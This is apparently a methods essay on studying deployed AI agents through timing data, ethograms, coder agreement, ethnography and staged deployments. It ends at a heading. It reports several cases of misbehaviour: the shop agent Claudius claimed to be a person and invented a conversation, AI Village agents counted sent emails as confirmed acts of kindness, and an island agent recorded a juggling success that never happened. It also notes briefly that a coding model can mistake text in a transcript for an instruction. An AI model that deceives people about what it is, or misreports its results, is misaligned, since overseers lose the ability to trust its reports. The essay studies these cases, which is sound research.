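An agent can wake on schedule and still post irregularly. Suppose it wakes every four hours and posts with the same probability *p* each time, independently of what it did before. In the long run, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts on half of its wakings gets about 0.71, which puts it in the ambiguous class. It must post on more than three-quarters of them to get below 0.5. Under this assumption, skipping alone never takes an agent above 1.0, which gives some support to Li's upper threshold. But the probability of posting is unlikely to stay constant if the forum is busy on some days and dull on others.

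Interruptions have a larger effect. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) notes that OpenClaw agents tend to run on local devices or in personal cloud containers, and an agent on a laptop would miss its heartbeats whenever the laptop was off. Li acknowledges that hosting problems, or differences in the agents' configured personalities, could have the same effect.

Li reports that the shutdown lasted 44 hours, which is itself an interruption in posting. A hypothetical agent that posts exactly every four hours, with nine gaps of 4 hours and one of 44, would have a coefficient of variation of 1.58, so Li's method would label it human-influenced. If it continued posting for the whole fourteen days, its coefficient would still be 1.02. Li describes removing only gaps of under a second. If the shutdown stayed in the data, no agent that posted every four hours both before and after it could have counted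 as autonomous.

Some accounts act at irregular intervals but are plainly automated. *Form Without Function* (2026) measures the gaps between all actions, including comments, by the 100 most active agents that were still posting near the end of its data. It classes 99 of them as irregular, using a cut-off of 0.7. Many had a median gap of under a minute, and the busiest performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Li's data also includes 118 posts with identical text ("Karma for Karma"), all from accounts in the most irregular class. A script seems a more likely source for these than someone typing a new prompt each time, though a person presumably set up the script.

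Fast posting is limited evidence that an agent acted without its operator's direction. Lewis found that an agent called Dominus posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one, and argues that signatures like this rule out a human puppeteer. They do rule out a person typing the comments, but an operator could have asked for both in one prompt and left the software to submit them together.

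It is also uncertain how many agents kept to the four-hour rhythm. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) placed 220,461 events from the forum's first week on a four-hour clock face and measured how far they bunched together. The result was 0.03 on a scale from 0 (spread evenly) to 1 (all at the same point). This doesn't refute Li, since agents could each be regular but start at different times, and Eziz had no record of individual heartbeats. But the regular accounts in Li's paper made a median of 11.3 posts a day, or about one every two hours, which is too many for an agent that visits every four hours and posts once per visit. Some of these accounts may have used a shorter heartbeat or an ordinary timed script.

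### Li's checks on the classes

Li did not know, for any account, whether a person had prompted each post. Li acknowledges this and looks for support in other signals that should accompany human involvement.

In the version of 7 February, which covered ten days and required only three posts per account, Li found that owners with no Twitter followers, a possible sign of a throwaway account, were behind 18.3% of the agents with the most regular timing and 28.5% of those with the most irregular. Promotional and similar content also increased with irregularity. Li argued that these relationships would not appear if the timing classes captured only random variation.

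Five days later, with more data and a minimum of five posts, neither content nor ownership was still significantly associated with timing (*P* = 0.20 and 0.42). Li now interprets the signals as independent, each capturing a different side of human involvement. That is possible, since an operator can have an agent post advertisements on a schedule. But signals that are unrelated to the timing classes can't corroborate them, and by the first version's argument, the lack of association counts against the classes. Li's best defence is that the later content check matched keywords, which may be too crude to detect the difference.

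The later version therefore relies mainly on the shutdown. After a security breach, Moltbook went offline and reset every agent's access token, so operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall, and concludes that human-operated agents returned first.

An account's early return shows that its operator was paying attention. An operator who noticed the restart and renewed the token within an hour may then have left the agent to run on its scheduled heartbeat. If the shutdown period was not removed from the data, the way the measure is calculated also partly produces the result, because an account that posted shortly before the shutdown and soon after it has a very long gap in its record.

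The 36.9% is close to the irregular share in the first version of the paper, but that share is 54.8% in the second version. Elsewhere, Li reports that 47.9% of accounts were autonomous from 3 to 6 February, and says this is because heartbeat agents needed no reconfiguration and so resumed before human operators did. That contradicts both the account of the token reset and the claim about who returned first.

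The date of the restart is doubtful. Li dates the outage from 17:35 on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, nearly 68 hours. An outage of 44 hours would have ended on 2 February, and Li counts 101 comments from four spam accounts on that day. The archive Eziz used has no comments for 41.7 hours, up to 04:20 on 2 February, but it has 38,166 posts from the same period. If the site came back on 2 February and Li counted the first six hours from the 3rd, the comparison missed the accounts that returned first.

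Li reports that the main patterns held when the thresholds were moved by 0.1 in either direction, and published the code. Li also says the work took under three weeks and that errors may remain. The timing classes may still contain some information about human prompting, but nobody has measured how much.

### What regular timing leaves open

Posting at regular intervals is good evidence of automation, but it doesn't show where the content came from. An operator can write "praise my coin on every visit" in the instructions and then leave the agent alone for a month. The timing of the posts would look autonomous, although the operator chose their message. Li notes that an operator could also schedule prompts at even intervals.

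People other than the operator also write parts of an agent's instructions. According to Lewis, OpenClaw's template for SOUL.md includes the lines "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." If the operator never edits the file, the agent still gets a prompt to reflect on its identity, which neither the operator nor the model's developer wrote. Moltbook's file, which the site can change at any time, included a suggestion to start discussions about life as an agent. A post about machine consciousness could result from either file. It could also be a response to other agents' posts, which are part of the setting.

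### Evidence closer to the source

A researcher can start with the instruction files, which the operator can hand over. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw, describes where an investigator can find an agent's model setting, persona and rules on the operator's machine, along with a record of the files OpenClaw inserted. The researcher needs the versions in force when the post appeared, because the operator or the agent may have edited them since.

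The operator's logs can show what set off a particular post. *MacAgentBench* (2026) reproduces a system prompt in which a heartbeat arrives as a message with standard wording, so a researcher can distinguish it from something a person typed. Under the same prompt, the agent is meant to answer HEARTBEAT_OK when nothing needs attention, so a log could also reveal wakings that produced no post, which Li's method can't detect. A person may still have influenced a post that follows a heartbeat, because the heartbeat runs in the agent's main session, where an earlier chat with the operator may still be in the model's input. Operators can alter their logs, so it helps to compare the logged times with the forum's record.

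Files and logs show what the agent received, but the researcher has to run the agent again to find out which part of that input affected its behaviour. In the invented example below, a researcher gives copies of an agent the same forum page 50 times in each condition and counts the posts they write about religion.

| What the agent receives (invented) | Religious posts in 50 runs |
|---|---|
| All its instructions | 21 |
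| Everything except the operator's persona file | 4 |
| Everything except Moltbook's suggestions | 19 |
| Neither | 3 |

Here the operator's file accounts for most of the behaviour. The remaining three posts come from the model's defaults, the rest of the scaffold or the forum page, and the researcher could separate these by changing the model or the page. If the full agent had produced no religious posts, a live prompt would become a more likely explanation for the original one. It wouldn't be certain, because zero in 50 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. At that rate, an agent that wakes six times a day would produce such a post every few days.

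The same approach works on the live forum. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) put thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook with identical heartbeat files. It varied the persona file, the model and the operating rules in three separate experiments, changing only one in each. It also denied the agents permission to rewrite their persona files, to keep the personas as assigned. Because the researchers were the operators, they could know whether anyone had prompted a post. Running Li's measure on agents like these, with people prompting some of the posts at recorded times, would show how often the measure is right.

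## Turning records into counts of behaviour

Suppose the furniture shop gives a researcher a month of chats, including tool calls, and wants to know whether its agent is too generous. The researcher can't count generosity directly, so they have to decide which actions would be signs of it and then identify those actions in the same way in every chat.

The biologist Jeanne Altmann (1974), in *Observational Study of Behavior*, lists five things the question of whether male monkeys are more aggressive than females could mean. For example, males might spend more of the day in aggressive behaviour, start more fights, or do more damage in them. The shop's question is just as vague. The agent might offer refunds in many chats, offer large ones, or offer them before it asks what went wrong, and each of these needs a different count.

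### Building an ethogram

An ethogram is a list of defined behaviours that fixes these choices. To build one, the researcher first reads perhaps a hundred randomly chosen chats and notes what the agent does. A list written before this reading would probably include refund offers but miss odd behaviour, such as the agent asking twice for the same photo of a broken leg.

Each definition should then name something a second reader could point to in the record. "Tries to placate the customer" requires a guess about motive, unlike the invented entries below.

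| Behaviour (invented) | Counts when | Doesn't count when |
|---|---|---|
| Early refund offer | The agent offers money before its first question | The customer has already asked for that sum |
| Refund paid | The refund tool returns a success message | The agent only writes that it has paid |
| Repeated request | The agent asks for something the customer has already sent | The agent asks for a clearer copy |
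| Handover | The agent calls the handover tool | The agent suggests phoning the shop |

The agent may also state a purpose, for instance by writing "I'll offer €40 to calm her down" before making the offer. This is worth recording, but in a separate column. If stated purposes determine the category, an agent that explains itself will seem to behave differently from one that takes the same actions silently.

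Altmann also separates events, which happen at an instant, from states, which last. A refund offer is an event, and waiting for the courier's system is a state. Counting events shows how often something happens, while timing states shows how much of the day the agent spends in them. Event counts also need a denominator, such as the number of chats. An agent that made 300 refund offers in 3,000 chats offered refunds at half the rate of one that made 200 in 1,000.

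After testing the list of behaviours on some records, the researcher finalises it and codes records that weren't in the test. If a behaviour that isn't on the list turns up in the 600th chat, the researcher either counts it as "other" or adds it and recodes everything from the first chat. If the researcher added it without recoding, the behaviour would seem to have begun in the week somebody noticed it.

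### Choosing which records to read

Altmann's rules for choosing what to watch also apply to choosing which parts of a log to read. An observer can't watch every baboon at once, and although a log may contain every action of every agent, a person or a paid model still has to read it.

| Sampling rule | With animals | With logs | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad libitum | Note whatever catches the eye | Browse, or collect striking screenshots | Favours conspicuous behaviour and wordy agents |
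| Focal | Follow one individual for a set time and record all its listed actions | Read one randomly chosen session from start to finish | Covers few agents, and loses them when they leave the log |
| Scan | Note what each individual is doing at set moments | Check what every running agent is doing on the hour | Catches long activities and misses brief ones |
| All occurrences | Record every case of one behaviour in the whole group | Search for every refund payment | Misses cases that don't look like the search term |

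The Moltbook posts that went viral were in effect an ad libitum sample. Altmann thinks such samples are useful for finding ideas and catching rare events, but not for comparing frequencies, because an observer can't tell a real difference from a difference in what was noticed. For example, she and her husband, Stuart Altmann, had found a midday peak in the social behaviour of baboons, but they suspected that observers had been more willing to take breaks when little was happening. A researcher who skims dull sessions and reads quarrels closely will produce the same kind of peak.

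Some researchers tried to correct ad libitum data by adjusting for how often each animal was in view. Altmann warns that this can make the bias worse. For example, a long chase brings even a shy animal into the open, so adjusting for how rarely it is usually seen would overcount its chases.

The rules can be combined. Altmann found that an observer following one animal could often also record every case of some conspicuous behaviour in the whole group. The shop's researcher could search for every refund payment and also read 50 random chats in full. Reading the chats would turn up refunds that the agent promised but never paid.

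### Thirteen agents on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues at MIT (2026) applied this approach in a controlled simulation. Each agent was alone on a simulated island, with no customers, colleagues or other agents. The researchers studied the agents as an ethologist would study an unfamiliar species, and because the simulator recorded everything, they could check results in ways that field researchers rarely can.

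Each agent was a coding assistant, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, with a simulated body that could walk, jump, and pick up, place and throw objects. It received the positions of everything on the island as text. The island had raised platforms, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and the agent had no assigned task. The software opened each session with the word "Begin", and whenever the agent stopped, the software sent it a message to carry on doing whatever it wanted. Every hour the software cleared the agent's context and put the objects back, but kept the agent's memory files. Thirteen agents ran for thirty hours each from identical starts.

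Cloos and colleagues watched replays, noted which activities recurred and drew up a fixed list of 25 in five categories: building, ground patterns, sports, climbing and experiments. Opus 4.7 then read the transcripts and divided each hour into labelled spans, with extra categories for resting, working on files and outages. Each span had to last at least five minutes, so the timelines can't show shorter activities.

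The coding instructions were to label the concrete behaviour rather than the agent's broader motive. The "experiment" category follows this rule less strictly, because the researchers use it for episodes in which an agent states a hypothesis, tests it and records a discovery. An agent that tested things without comment might get a different label.

The thirteen agents behaved very differently. Eight reached the Spire, the highest point on the island, at times ranging from hour 2 to hour 30. Four built a tower of at least ten blocks. Agent 12 drew figures on the ground, including an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat, in 25 consecutive sessions and never stepped onto a raised platform. A researcher who had watched only agent 12 would have concluded that the agents draw and don't climb. The island was the same for all of them, so the differences presumably began with chance variation in the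 model's output and then persisted through the memory files.

Agent 12 stayed on the ground, and the counts alone don't explain why. Its memory file lists the claim that jumping barely lifts it as "verified", followed by advice not to waste time on climbing. Other agents repeatedly jumped onto the same platforms.

Agents' notes can also be wrong, so a coder who reads only the first note about an event may count a success that never happened. Agent 10 recorded that it had juggled two blocks for ten cycles without a drop. It then tried fifty cycles and finished in 2.4 seconds, although a single throw took about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down. Its program had been grabbing each block again just after releasing it. The agent noticed this, added a correction to its memory and managed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds.

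### Other models, and agents without the persona file

Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents on GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6. Both groups took up a much narrower range of activities. Only one GPT-5.5 agent reported building a tower, and no Kimi agent reported laying out a ground pattern. But each model ran inside its own coding assistant, so the comparison can't separate the model's effect from the assistant's. The count also came from the agents' own memory files, and the GPT-5.5 agents' files grew more slowly, so they may have left out more activities. However, the timelines show the GPT-5.5 agents spending more time resting or working on files, so differences in note-taking probably don't explain the whole gap.

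The main agents also had a persona file, SOUL.md, in the style of OpenClaw's, which described them as curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. They might have varied their activities because they were following this description. Cloos and colleagues ran five more Claude agents without the file and with a much shorter system prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. With five agents, only a large difference would have been noticeable, and these agents still received the message to do whatever they wanted.

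Cloos and colleagues identify play by four signs: self-made rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and goals pursued for their own sake. A language model searched each thirty-hour run for episodes with at least one of these signs and found an average of 38 for Opus 4.7, 22 for Kimi and 15 for GPT-5.5. In a separate comparison of ten-hour records, Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on each sign. These scores are summed over episodes, so an agent that is more active overall will score higher. Cloos and colleagues leave open whether the agents experience any fun.

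### Removing a memory to see what it did

The researchers next gave each of the thirteen agents an hour and a specific goal, and compared them with thirteen newcomers whose memory files were blank. The experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the Spire, compared with 3.5 for newcomers. Eight experienced agents and two newcomers built more than two five-block towers. Twelve cubes are enough for only two such towers, but throwing the rock hard creates more cubes. The groups did about equally well at building a single tall tower.

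To test whether the notes were responsible, Cloos and colleagues picked three agents and erased every mention of one belief from each agent's memory. They ran the intact and edited versions five times on each goal.

| Agent | Erased belief | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Throwing the rock hard makes new blocks | Five-block towers fell from six to two on average |
| 7 | Towers need throwing, because placing is unreliable (false) | Its tallest tower grew |
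| 1 | Throwing during a jump sends a block higher | Time to land a block on the Spire rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes |

Agent 2's scores on the other three goals didn't change, which is good evidence that the notes on the rock gave it that particular skill. Agent 1 put more objects on the Spire without its note, perhaps because it went back to placing them by hand. These tests concern three selected histories, and the five runs of agent 2 are evidence about only one agent.

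### From counts to traits

Psychologists sometimes treat counts of behaviour as signs of a trait, a tendency that recurs across situations and differs between individuals. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for traits in a sample of 27,803 recorded runs, covering 80 models and 50 scaffolds. They drew the sample from 345,667 runs from 21 sources. These are publicly released benchmark runs, although the paper describes them as "in the wild".

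Zhao and colleagues calculated 318 features. For 211 of them, they used the language model GPT-OSS-120B to label each step of a run with the kinds of action it contained, such as planning, reasoning or executing. Those 211 features describe how often each kind of action occurred, which kinds occurred in the same step, which kinds followed others, and when in the run they occurred. The other 107 came from a program that counts types of word, such as pronouns and negations.

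After subtracting the estimated effects of task and scaffold, the researchers kept a feature only if it passed three tests:

- **Stability.** They split each model's runs on a task into random halves, and the two sets of averages had to correlate at 0.7 or more, after a correction for the smaller samples.
- **Consistency.** Models that scored high on one kind of task had to score high on others too, with an average correlation of at least 0.3.
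- **Discrimination.** At least 10% of the remaining variation had to lie between models and not between runs of the same model.

Seventy-nine features passed. Factor analysis then identifies a few underlying dimensions, called factors, that could account for the correlations among many features. For example, models that often plan after evaluating also tend to plan after reflecting, so one factor can represent both. The analysis produced two factors from the action features and four from the language features.

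| Factor | What a high-scoring model does |
|---|---|
| Planful | States what it will do next at almost every step |
| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just seen before acting |
| Talkative | Writes in full sentences, though not necessarily more of them |
| Responsible | Writes "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" |
| Energetic | Narrates its own checking, with cheerful interjections |
| Absolutist | Uses many negations and words like "always" |

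The names cover more than the features measure. For example, a model can score high on Responsible for saying "please" even if it deletes the wrong file.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis twelve times, leaving out a different kind of task each time, and the two action factors barely changed. The language features produced four factors in only six of the twelve repeats, and the Absolutist factor was the least stable. The factors also had little to do with how models described themselves, so asking a model about its habits is a poor substitute for counting what it does. For example, the Energetic factor should match extraversion on a personality questionnaire, but the correlation was 0.07.

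This is fairly good evidence that models differ consistently across benchmark tasks, but weaker evidence that they have traits in the everyday sense. The three tests had already discarded the features that changed most from task to task, so the remaining ones were likely to look stable. A correlation of 0.3 is also low enough that a model could plan carefully on one task and hardly at all on another. Testing whether deployed agents keep such tendencies from one setting to the next requires a crossed design.

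### Agreement between coders

The Planful and Deliberate factors are only as good as the labels behind them. The usual check is to have two coders label the same records independently, but coders can agree often by chance, especially when a behaviour is rare. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people code 100 episodes for early refund offers.

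| Episodes (invented) | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 10 | 5 |
| First coder: no | 5 | 80 |

They agree on 90% of the episodes. Each says yes to 15 episodes and no to 85, so if their answers were unrelated, they would still agree on 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 74.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61, which means they achieved about 61% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

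Zhao and colleagues compared the labels that GPT-OSS-120B and one person gave to 56 steps from eight runs. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.30 over all ten kinds of action, 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. The model labelled 22 steps as planning and the person labelled 11. The person labelled 13 steps as "memory" and the model labelled none. Kappa for memory was therefore zero, even though the two agreed on the other 43 steps (77%), where neither used the label.

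Fifty-six steps is a small sample, and with a single human coder we can't tell whether the model made coding errors or the categories were vague. The stability tests don't remove this worry. If the coding model counts every "let me" as planning, it will do so in both halves of the data, and an agent that often writes "let me" will appear to plan a lot in each.

A low kappa is a reason to go through the disagreements, tighten the definitions and try again on new records. Researchers should calculate kappa separately for each behaviour, because good agreement on a common one can hide poor agreement on a rare one. A high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are right, since both coders may make the same mistake.

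### Correcting the count

Suppose the shop's researcher has a language model code every chat, and it flags 6% of them for a false promise, such as a delivery date the agent had no way of knowing. To correct this figure, the researcher needs two error rates from a hand-coded sample. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the coder flags. Specificity is the share of other chats that it correctly leaves alone. The calculation is the one used earlier for agent accounts on a forum, written as rates:

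true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 (all invented figures),

true rate = (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 3.9%

In 1,000 chats, then, about 39 contain a false promise. The coder catches 31 of them and flags another 29 chats by mistake.

Counting rare behaviours requires very high specificity because nearly all the chats lack the behaviour and could be wrongly flagged. If only 10 chats in 10,000 contained a false promise, the same coder would catch 8 and wrongly flag about 300. A specificity of 99.9% would cut the false alarms to about 10.

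The correction also depends heavily on knowing the specificity accurately. If the researcher hand-coded 200 chats without a false promise and the model wrongly flagged six, the specificity would come out at 97%, but anything from about 93.6% to 98.6% would be compatible with that sample. Over this range, the corrected rate runs from zero to about 5.9%. (At the low end the formula gives a negative number, which means that false alarms alone could explain every flag.)

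For a rare behaviour, it is often better to have a person read every flagged chat. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find the cases the model missed, so the researcher should also read a random sample of the unflagged chats.

### When a language model does the coding

Coding Zhao and colleagues' 947,383 steps by hand would be impractical, but a language model can read thousands of transcripts in the time a person needs for a few dozen. However, the transcripts usually include the agent's own account of what it did. A coder that accepts this account will count the juggling record as real, or a refund as paid because the agent wrote "I've refunded you". To avoid this when scoring play across the three Claude models, Cloos and colleagues told the judge to reconstruct events from actions and their results and to use speech only for interpretation. Where the software keeps its own record,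 researchers can check labels against it, as Anthropic did with code changes.

The coder may also miss the same things the agent missed. Opus 4.7 coded the timelines of agents that were also running on Opus 4.7. The instructions included checks on timestamps and label names, but not on whether a person would have chosen the same labels. A model from another developer would be a useful second coder, though similar training data could still lead both models to make the same mistakes.

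The coder's error rates may also differ between agents, which can bias comparisons. If the coder recognises false promises in long, chatty replies but misses them in short ones, the chattier agent will look less honest. The researcher then needs a hand-coded sample for each agent. Hiding the agents' names, as Cloos and colleagues did before the play scoring, helps reduce favouritism, but writing style may still identify a model.

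The coding model may also mistake text in a transcript for an instruction. If a customer writes "mark this complaint as resolved", for example, the model might do so. Researchers can check for this by inserting a few such lines into test transcripts. If the developer updates the coding model halfway through a study, a jump in the count of false promises may come from the update rather than from the agent being studied. Researchers should therefore use one fixed version throughout and keep the exact coding instructions with the results.

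## Ethnography and staged deployments

Researchers can count an action accurately and still be misled if they misunderstand what it means in that setting. Two studies of Wikipedia's bots counted the same kind of edit and reached nearly opposite conclusions about it.

### Did Wikipedia's bots fight?

*Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) examined how often Wikipedia bots reverted one another, or undid each other's changes by restoring an earlier version of the page. The bots were simple scripts, years before today's language models, that fixed links, updated notices and removed vandalism. The researchers computed a hash, a short code that identifies a text exactly, for every version of every article in 13 language editions from 2001 to about 2010. If a new version had the same hash as an old one, the changes in between had been undone. The researchers also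 identified 1,549 bots and their owners.

On English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the decade, compared with 3 times for people reverting other people, but bots also made far more edits. Only about 0.2% of bots' edits were reverts of other bots, whereas 7.9% of people's edits were reverts of other people, and Tsvetkova and colleagues accept that the totals don't show bots fighting more than humans. They put more weight on the pattern over time. Bots typically reverted each other about a month apart, sometimes for years. When one bot on English Wikipedia had reverted another, the second had also reverted the first in 46% of cases, compared with 9% for people. Tsvetkova and colleagues describe these exchanges as sterile "fights" and suggest that the fights arose because bot owners had no formal way to coordinate.

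Geiger and Halfaker (2017) doubted this in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*. Both had contributed to Wikipedia for over ten years and had not heard of conflict on that scale. They extracted 924,945 reverts between bots from seven language editions up to the end of 2016, of which 561,936 were in articles. Half of the article reverts undid an edit that was at least 62 days old, and in 93.9% of them the reverted bot never responded on the same article.

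They then read examples, including one that began in 2009, when an editor renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States by adding spaces around the dash, as the style guide then required. An older page that forwarded readers to the article still pointed to the previous title, so a bot called Xqbot corrected it. Seven months later, another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot changed the forwarding page back. This restored the earlier text exactly, so it counts as a revert, but the two bots were running the same code to do the same job. Any disagreement was between the human editors, over the spaces around the dash.

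Repairs like this one and updates to links between language editions made up 95.8% of the article reverts. At most 4% could have been conflict between bots. Geiger and Halfaker then kept only the unexplained or hostile-looking cases in which a pair of bots reverted each other more than once on the same page within 180 days. This left 3,007 reverts, or about 0.5%.

Some of those were real conflicts. Mathbot wrote links in a long form that FrescoBot was programmed to shorten, and the two undid each other's work 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012. In July 2016, a bug made CyberBot II delete references that AnomieBOT then restored, and they reverted each other 396 times before someone told the developer.

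Tsvetkova and colleagues found that 46% of bot pairs reverted each other, while Geiger and Halfaker found that 93.9% of reverts went unanswered. The likely reason for the difference is that the first study added up each pair's reverts across all articles, whereas the second looked at one article at a time. If bot A reverts bot B on the page about Estonia, and B reverts A on the page about Niels Bohr, the first method counts a mutual pair and the second counts two unanswered reverts. Bots that repair links across a whole encyclopedia will often produce this pattern without ever reverting each other on the same page.

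The 0.5% isn't a direct correction of the earlier paper, because it covers six more years. In 2013 Wikipedia moved its language links to a central database, and bots removed the old links in bulk. Reverts between bots in English articles rose from 13,512 in 2010 to 99,694 in 2013, so routine work makes up more of the later data, and the share of real fights before 2011 may have been higher. However, Tsvetkova and colleagues themselves traced most of the disagreement to bots that maintained language links, so Geiger and Halfaker are probably right about the earlier period too. The first study established that bots often undid one another's edits, slowly and in both directions. It took the second to find out what the bots were doing. (What Wikipedia would be like without a given bot is another matter, for which an outage is better evidence than any number of reverts.)

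### Trace ethnography

Ethnographers study a group by spending a long time with its members, watching what they do and asking about it. Geiger and Halfaker used trace ethnography, in which the researcher learns to read a community's logs the way its experienced members do. They distinguish this from "lurker ethnography", in which someone reads the logs but never interviews anyone or takes part.

For a single revert, the two researchers looked at what had changed and at the summary the bot had left with its edit. They then read both bots' other edits, the owners' applications for permission to run the bots, any complaints on discussion pages, and the rules in force on that date. Each checked the other's interpretation, and for some cases they also asked other Wikipedia volunteers.

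Nobody could do this for half a million reverts, so the researchers alternated between reading and counting. They picked cases from the extremes and the middle of the data, such as very fast and very slow reverts. When they recognised a type of work, they wrote a rule to find its typical wording in edit summaries and checked a random sample of the matches. Then they returned to the reverts that no rule had matched. They ended up with more than 60 rules. Checking the samples showed that one rule for language links also matched bots that were linking to pages in their own language for other reasons, so the researchers narrowed it. Checking also mattered because edit summaries could be wrong, as when CyberBot II was deleting references under summaries that still described it as rescuing them.

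The method depends heavily on the researchers' judgement. Both authors had worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, and one still did, so they may have been inclined to see Wikipedia's bots as well run. They also knew the English edition much better than the others. They published their code and samples of the edits, so readers can check at least some of their decisions.

### Following a complaint through the shop

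At the invented furniture shop, an ethnographer would study the agent along with the people around it. A shop that is pleased with its agent is more likely to admit a researcher, so it would help to also study a shop that gave up its agent after a month.

The researcher might follow a single complaint from the customer's first message through the agent's draft, the staff member who takes over and the courier, to the manager's Monday meeting about ratings. Some of what happens along the way isn't logged. For example, if staff have agreed among themselves to approve any refund under €30 without reading the chat, their approvals will still look careful in the log.

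Researchers should write field notes the same day, with times that match the log, and should separate what happened from their interpretation of it. For example, "14:10, Marta deletes the agent's draft and pays €60" is an observation, while "Marta doesn't trust it with legal threats" is an interpretation, which she can confirm or reject. In an interview, showing her that draft and asking why she deleted it is better than asking what she thinks of AI, because people describe particular events more reliably than their general habits.

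If the researcher comes to believe that staff rewrite the agent's drafts when customers are angry, the next step is to look for angry chats in which staff left the draft alone and calm ones in which they rewrote it. These cases might show that staff rewrote drafts only on days when the manager was in the office, a pattern the researcher would miss by collecting only more angry chats.

Ethnographers usually stop when new cases no longer change their account, a point they call saturation. Researchers can reach it too early if they keep talking to the same few people, so the last cases should be as different from the earlier ones as possible, for example night shifts, new staff and a customer who gave up. Staff may also behave better while someone is watching. Comparing logs from the weeks before the visit with logs from the visit itself gives some idea of how much their behavior changed.

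### An agent that ran an office shop

Researchers can deploy an agent themselves, with real tools and real people but within limits, instead of finding one already at work. They then control the records, but they also choose the agent's task, its instructions and often who it interacts with, and all three affect its behavior.

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, opened a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with staff over Slack. Andon Labs employees filled the shelves. The agent's email tool couldn't send real emails, and Andon Labs employees played the wholesaler without telling the agent. The organisers had the shop's accounts, the messages and the agent's notes.

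Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius promised only to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave Anthropic staff a discount although, as one of them pointed out, they made up 99% of its customers. It then announced an end to discount codes but offered them again within days.

Overnight on 31 March it also began to claim that it was a person. It invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer and red tie, and tried to send Anthropic's security team many emails. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this, but concedes that parts of the set-up were deceptive, since the agent had been told that it was emailing customers when it was really on Slack. Rerunning copies of the agent with accurate instructions could show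 whether the deception contributed.

The customers were also unusual, because they worked for an AI company and tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could chat with it. Claudius's losses are good evidence of how it responds to people like that, but weaker evidence of how it would do in an ordinary office.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, in which the agent moved to newer models and got revised instructions, a customer database, a web browser and access to what each item had cost. It also opened shops in New York and London. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. But the organisers made changes throughout, with no clean break between the phases, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. Anthropic gives much of the credit to making the agent follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before quoting them. That is plausible,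 but the staff had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, and less haggling would raise profits even if the agent had not improved.

One addition was a second agent, Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive and was meant to impose discipline. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour also approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite Seymour's management. A researcher who had coded only discounts and giveaways would have called the addition a success.

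The company also let reporters in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom test the set-ups from both phases, because its own staff were making fewer attempts to trick the agent. Anthropic thinks the novelty may have worn off, and notes that an AI-run shop in the office had come to seem normal. An ethnographer could have looked into whether staff were bored, their tricks had stopped working, or they had begun to rely on the shop for lunch, since sales figures would look similar in all three cases.

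### AI Village

Sage, a non-profit, has run AI Village since April 2025. At the start, four agents, each with its own computer, shared a group chat and the goal of raising as much money for charity as they could. The agents raised about $2,000, according to *My pitch for the AI Village*. The organisers later added agents and changed the goal repeatedly. Anyone can watch the agents or replay past days, so outsiders can check what happened. The programmer Simon Willison, for instance, used data from the replay page to trace a single email through four work sessions (Willison, 2025, *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*).

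That email came from the week of 22 December 2025, when ten agents had the goal of doing random acts of kindness. The organisers asked for as many acts as possible, for a variety of people, and said an act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's account of the week, is mostly a language model's summary and carries a warning that it may contain mistakes. It describes hundreds of thank-you emails to developers and educators. By Christmas Day the agents had counted 157 acts.

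The agents' strict checks established only that each email had been sent. The summary mentions one clearly positive reply, from someone with a chair-caning business. Under the organisers' rule, the total should have been far below 157.

The goal asked for large numbers and for contact with people, and the agents had email accounts, so bulk email was an obvious solution. This week therefore doesn't show that agents tend to write to strangers when left alone. The more informative finding is that the agents replaced confirmed appreciation with sent emails, since that seems to have been their own doing. But the ten agents shared a chat and could copy one another, so they are closer to one case than to ten.

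### Agents of Chaos

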